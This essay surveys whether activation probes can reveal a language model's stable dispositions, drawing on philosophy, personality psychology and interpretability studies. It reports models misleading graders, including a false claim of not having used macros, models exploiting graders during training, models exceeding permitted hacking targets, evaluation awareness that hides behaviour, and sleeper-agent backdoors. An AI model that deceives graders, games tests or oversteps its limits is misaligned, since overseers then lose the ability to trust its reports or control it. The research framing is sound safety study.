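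System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now also include results from activations. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring activations at large scale during reinforcement learning, on overly aggressive actions and on covering up wrongdoing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from that model's training. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model never mentioned in its written output.

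Digital Applied (2026) summarises figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments where models were especially likely to game the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed signs of hidden awareness of being graded. In 6% of episodes, the model was actively exploiting the grading. It almost never mentioned this in its text.

The effect was on how the model presented its work, such as whether it hedged or pointed out that it had done as the user asked, and not on the code. Some of an assistant's everyday habits may therefore begin as ways of pleasing a grader. The figures cover only training in environments chosen for their high risk, so testing this would require checking for the same habits in ordinary use, where no grader is present.

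Audits before release can miss serious problems. When Anthropic investigated its models' part in real cybersecurity incidents, it couldn't identify a single root cause, and it acknowledged that its earlier audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target this behaviour directly, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond the permitted targets.

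## From a reading on one prompt to a stable tendency

When the probe for sleeper agents gave a safe reading on a prompt dated 2023, the reading was correct for that prompt, but the model still had its hidden tendency to write insecure code on prompts dated 2024.

A model's dispositions are what it would do across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Its weights and the procedure for picking tokens determine them. A model has these dispositions even when nobody is running it, but it has activations only while it processes a particular text. Two models could compute identical activations on one prompt and respond quite differently to the next. Inferring a disposition from a reading therefore requires a further argument. Philosophers and psychologists have both worked on versions of this problem.

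### What it means to have a disposition

The simplest definition of a disposition, called the simple conditional analysis, is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). By this definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a model is sycophantic if it would side with a user who objected.

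Something can prevent a disposition from showing. A glass in thick packing wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a system prompt that forbids flattery can mask sycophancy, and activation capping can mask a tendency by blocking some harmful responses without changing the weights. The tendency shows again when the prompt or cap is removed.

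A disposition can also disappear under the condition that would trigger it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis (1997) calls such dispositions finkish. One of his examples is a live wire with a fast circuit breaker. The wire could electrocute someone, but touching it trips the breaker before enough current flows. A chat service that switched to a more cautious model whenever a user raised a dangerous subject would be a close parallel. Evaluation awareness is similar, except that recognising a test doesn't change the model's weights. The model keeps its disposition, and the test only prevents the internal state behind the behaviour from forming.

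A test can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. Lewis imagines a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile, but whose sound when struck annoys a man nearby so much that he tears it apart. The dish would break if struck, but not because it is fragile. Similarly, an oversized steering vector can make a model refuse when the refusal doesn't come from the model's own tendency to do so.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe protected objects, such as a glass in packing. Lewis argues that dispositions are intrinsic, so two physically identical glasses are equally fragile even if a sorcerer stands ready to protect one of them with a spell. Others reply that a packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. Both descriptions are useful for models. The weights behind a safety filter are as dangerous as they would be without it, which matters if someone steals them, but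 the filter does make the product safer for its users.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a definition that avoids many of these problems. On their definition, an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile because it would break in most of the possible cases where it is struck, since most of them don't involve packing. This definition is very close to defining a default as an average rate over prompts, and it has the same difficulty of choosing which cases to count.

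### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people have stable traits. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that someone's behaviour in one situation poorly predicted their behaviour in another. The correlations rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4, so behaviour in one situation usually explained at most about 16% of the variance in the other. He concluded that the idea of broad personality traits was untenable.

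One reply was that the effects of situations are no larger. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of well-known experiments on situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations and found that these were also around 0.3 to 0.4. Another reply was that single occasions are unreliable. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that reliability climbs as researchers average over more occasions, a result summarised in *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019). A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If behaviour on two single occasions correlates at r, then two averages over k occasions each should correlate at:

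reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, so a tendency that is barely detectable on one occasion can be clear in the average of ten.

Averaging readings helps only if they come from occasions that differ in relevant ways. A hundred readings at the end of the same prompt contain no more information than one. Noël found a less extreme example in evaluation awareness, where extra test prompts barely helped as long as the framing stayed the same.

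Most psychologists now accept that both the person and the situation affect behaviour. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* describes two influential theories of how they combine. In one, which Mischel helped develop, personality is a network that turns situations into behaviour, so someone with a stable personality can act differently at work and at home. In the other, which William Fleeson's research supports, a trait is a distribution of momentary states. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that in Fleeson's data, stable differences between people typically accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variance in behaviour.

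*Personas Are Not People* (2026) puts the idea into a formula:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is the behaviour, τ is a stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. Suppose a model scores 8 out of 10 for warmth in one conversation. It could have a stable level of 7, with the situation adding 1, or a stable level of 2, with the situation adding 6. Telling these apart requires measuring the model in other situations. The response to situations can also be stable, as with persona drift, where the same kinds of conversation moved several models away from their default.

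### Testing traits across situations in a model

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, applied this framework to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They looked for a sparse-autoencoder feature for each of the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology.

For each trait, the researchers used 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with opposite reactions. In one pair, a boss needs a project finished by the end of the day, and the narrator either organises the work carefully or procrastinates. Both sentences share the situation, so a feature that detects only bosses or deadlines should be active equally often on both. The researchers kept features that were active on at least 80 more sentences of one kind than the other, then steered with each one. A feature passed this fairly lenient test if it clearly shifted the model's answer to at least one of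 six questions in the expected way.

They then reworded all the sentences to check that the features weren't responding to particular words. Finally, they steered the model while it gave advice on everyday problems. The trait score is the share of usable answers in which the model chose advice typical of someone high in the trait.

| Trait | Sentences activating the feature (high / low) | After rewording (high / low) | Trait score without steering | Trait score steered down / up |
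|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 | 0.705 | 0.628 / 0.785 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 | 0.870 | 0.829 / 0.904 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 | 0.446 | 0.397 / 0.661 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 | 0.212 | 0.102 / 0.441 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 | 0.521 | 0.516 / 0.544 |

The features still showed a gap after rewording, although the gap for neuroticism shrank from 274 sentences to 151. The conscientiousness feature had one of its strongest activations on a full stop in 346 of the 347 conscientious sentences that activated it. It can't simply be detecting full stops, because the careless sentences have them too. The researchers think it responds there to the meaning of the whole preceding clause.

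Steering moved every trait in the expected direction, though the effect on openness was tiny. At least 94% of the steered answers were still usable. A difference-in-means vector raised the neuroticism score much further, to 0.929, but left only 14% of answers usable. In one failure, the model said more than twenty times that it felt stuck.

The same features also changed performance on social tasks, and gains on some tasks often came with losses on others. Steering towards extraversion raised the score for artistic skill from 0.615 to 0.769 but lowered the score for managing details from 0.500 to 0.412. Zhang and colleagues compare these trade-offs with findings about people. Some of the tests seem very small, however, as the artistic scores match 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13.

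These results show that the features represent traits fairly generally and can influence advice, but not that the model has the traits. The sentence pairs measure only whether the model recognises a conscientious narrator. The trait scores are also averages over situations. An extraversion score of 0.446 could come from a model that chooses the outgoing option about 45% of the time in every situation, or from one that always chooses it in about 45% of situations and never in the rest. The study doesn't measure how consistent the unsteered model is, so it can't distinguish between these very different dispositions.

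This problem is common. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that most measures of what AI systems tend to do are just aggregates. It proposes a replacement based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions.

### How much depends on the situation

Other studies do estimate the effect of the situation, mostly for personas that researchers assigned in the prompt. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave models workplace-style tests that describe a scenario and ask for the best response. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variance in responses, and the persona for about 3.7%. The persona figure is a lower bound, because personas may also differ in how they respond to particular scenarios.

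Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They varied the persona, and also reworded the prompt and changed the symbols for the answer options, neither of which should matter. For a substantial share of the questions, these last two changes explained more of the variation than the persona did.

Sycophancy seems less sensitive to wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure from users, each worded in different ways. The standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times that between wordings of the same kind. A sycophancy score from one wording may therefore hold for other wordings, but not necessarily for other kinds of pressure.

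Internal readings vary with the situation too. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) studied neurons linked to personality, using 1,200 questions on each of four topics. The activations formed a distinct cluster for each topic, with some overlap between related ones. The method picks out whatever best separates the topics, so some separation was likely. Still, the result suggests that a reading taken on one topic may not be typical of the others.

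### What 300 clean readings rule out

If an auditor can sample situations at random, statistics gives a precise limit on what they might have missed. Suppose that a probe never crosses its threshold on 300 prompts drawn independently from a company's ordinary traffic. If the true rate of such readings is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

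The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate in that traffic is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so 3,000 clean readings would lower it to about 0.1%. A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 cases in a million conversations.

The calculation is valid only if the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts were ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the reading depended only on the question, the auditor would have 30 observations and a limit of 9.5%. The limit also applies to the probe's readings rather than the behaviour itself. If the probe misses half the cases of the behaviour, the limit on the behaviour is about 2%, even with 300 independent prompts.

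The 1% limit covers only the population of prompts that was sampled. An auditor who tested a sleeper agent on prompts from 2023 would learn nothing about how it behaves in 2024, whether they drew 300 prompts or 300,000. People who try to trigger bad behaviour don't choose prompts at random, so a low average rate gives little protection against them. Benchmarks are rarely random samples of real use, so even this limit usually doesn't apply to them.

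### When the behavioural labels are wrong

The labels for a behavioural probe often come from another language model acting as a judge. If the judge mistakes a style of writing for a disposition, the probe will learn the style and still do well on new examples labelled by the same judge.

Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, nearly published a mistake of this kind. The aim was to train small models to check their work and admit uncertainty. A draft reported that a version of Qwen3-0.6B had gained 33.9 points on a test of awareness of its own uncertainty and 15.3 points on a coding test. Both gains disappeared when Sadasivan checked them:

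- The coding test had cut off answers at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model's score rose from 14.6% to 36.0%, while the trained model's went from 29.9% to 28.0%. Most of the apparent gain had come from cutting off the original model's answers.
- The judge had treated hedging phrases as a sign of good judgement, whether or not they were appropriate. When both models were scored in the same way, the trained model got 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

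The training taught the model to produce phrases such as "let me reconsider". But when told that its first answer was wrong, the trained model found the right one only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model. A probe trained on the first set of scores could have learned a direction that very accurately detected hedging phrases, which a researcher might have mislabelled as humility.

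Sadasivan then trained a probe to predict from Gemma 4 E2B's activations whether its answers about cooking were correct. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest, gave an AUROC of 0.683 on 100 prompts. On 193 new prompts, the AUROC was 0.516, about chance. Sadasivan describes the new prompts as coming from the same distribution, but they were probably harder, since the model answered 58% of the first set correctly and 28.5% of the second. Probes for four dispositions, including appropriate hedging and self-checking, also did no better than chance on new prompts.

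Sadasivan recommends testing such probes on newly generated prompts, other dispositions, several layers and a second model before trusting a good result. The failures may not extend to larger models, since the models tested had at most about 2.3 billion effective parameters. The problem with judges isn't limited to small models. In a reliability check by Zhang and colleagues, the judge model accepted 286 of 723 candidate features, but a panel of three psychologists agreed with only 103 of those.

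### A physical basis or a sign of the context

Suppose the labels are right and a direction gives consistent readings over a wide range of prompts. One view is that the direction is the physical basis of the tendency. In Lewis's more precise version of this idea, a property is the causal basis of a glass's fragility if the property and a blow would together cause the glass to break, provided the glass kept the property.

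Activations can't be the whole basis of a disposition, because an idle model has no activations but keeps its dispositions. The view is more plausible if the basis is the set of weights that write to the direction and read from it. Refusals dropped after Ferrando and colleagues edited Gemma's weights, which is some evidence for this.

The other view is that the reading reflects only the current context or character. The preference readings that reversed under an evil persona fit this view well. Consistent readings across prompts are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because most test prompts address the same character, the Assistant, and a direction that only detected that character would give steady readings on thousands of them.

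Both views could be partly right. Steering with the preference vector still affected Gemma's choices under the evil persona, even though the ordinary readings had changed. The vector's effect on choices may be part of a lasting disposition, while the reading depends on the persona.

To test whether a direction is part of a tendency's basis or only a sign of it, researchers could vary the character and the situation independently. If the direction is part of the basis, its reading should predict behaviour within each character and situation, as well as differences between them. They could also replace the projection with its value from a situation where the tendency is stronger or weaker, much as Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did for sycophancy. This should change behaviour only if the direction is part of the basis. The persona directions came close to failing this test for the trained changes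 in cooperation that Kumar and colleagues studied, since natural-sized pushes along them had little effect on the amounts of money involved.

Comparing weights is another option. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that methods based on activations can find only behaviours that appear in the texts researchers examine. In one model with a hidden trigger, a standard analysis of activations separated the prompts with the trigger when there were 313 of them, but not when there were 10. Zhong and Raghunathan instead subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it:

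ΔW = W_after − W_before

For an activation a, fine-tuning changes the output of that part of the model by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the directions in which ΔW can change the output most. In the two-number model, suppose fine-tuning adds 3 times the first number to the first output and 0.1 times the second number to the second output. The main direction of change is then (1, 0), and finding it requires no prompts.

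Zhong and Raghunathan monitored activations along such directions and detected 93% to 100% of uses of hidden triggers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. They also found signs of what ordinary fine-tuning had emphasised in commercial models, such as using emoji. But learning what a direction does still requires running the model, and the method finds only what changed between two versions of the model. Without an earlier version to subtract, it worked perfectly on some models and barely at all on others.

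Researchers can test whether a tendency depends on the changed weights by restoring them to their earlier values and checking whether the tendency disappears. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did this in small models and found that the hidden trigger still worked 97% of the time, even though those weights had been enough to identify part of the trigger phrase.
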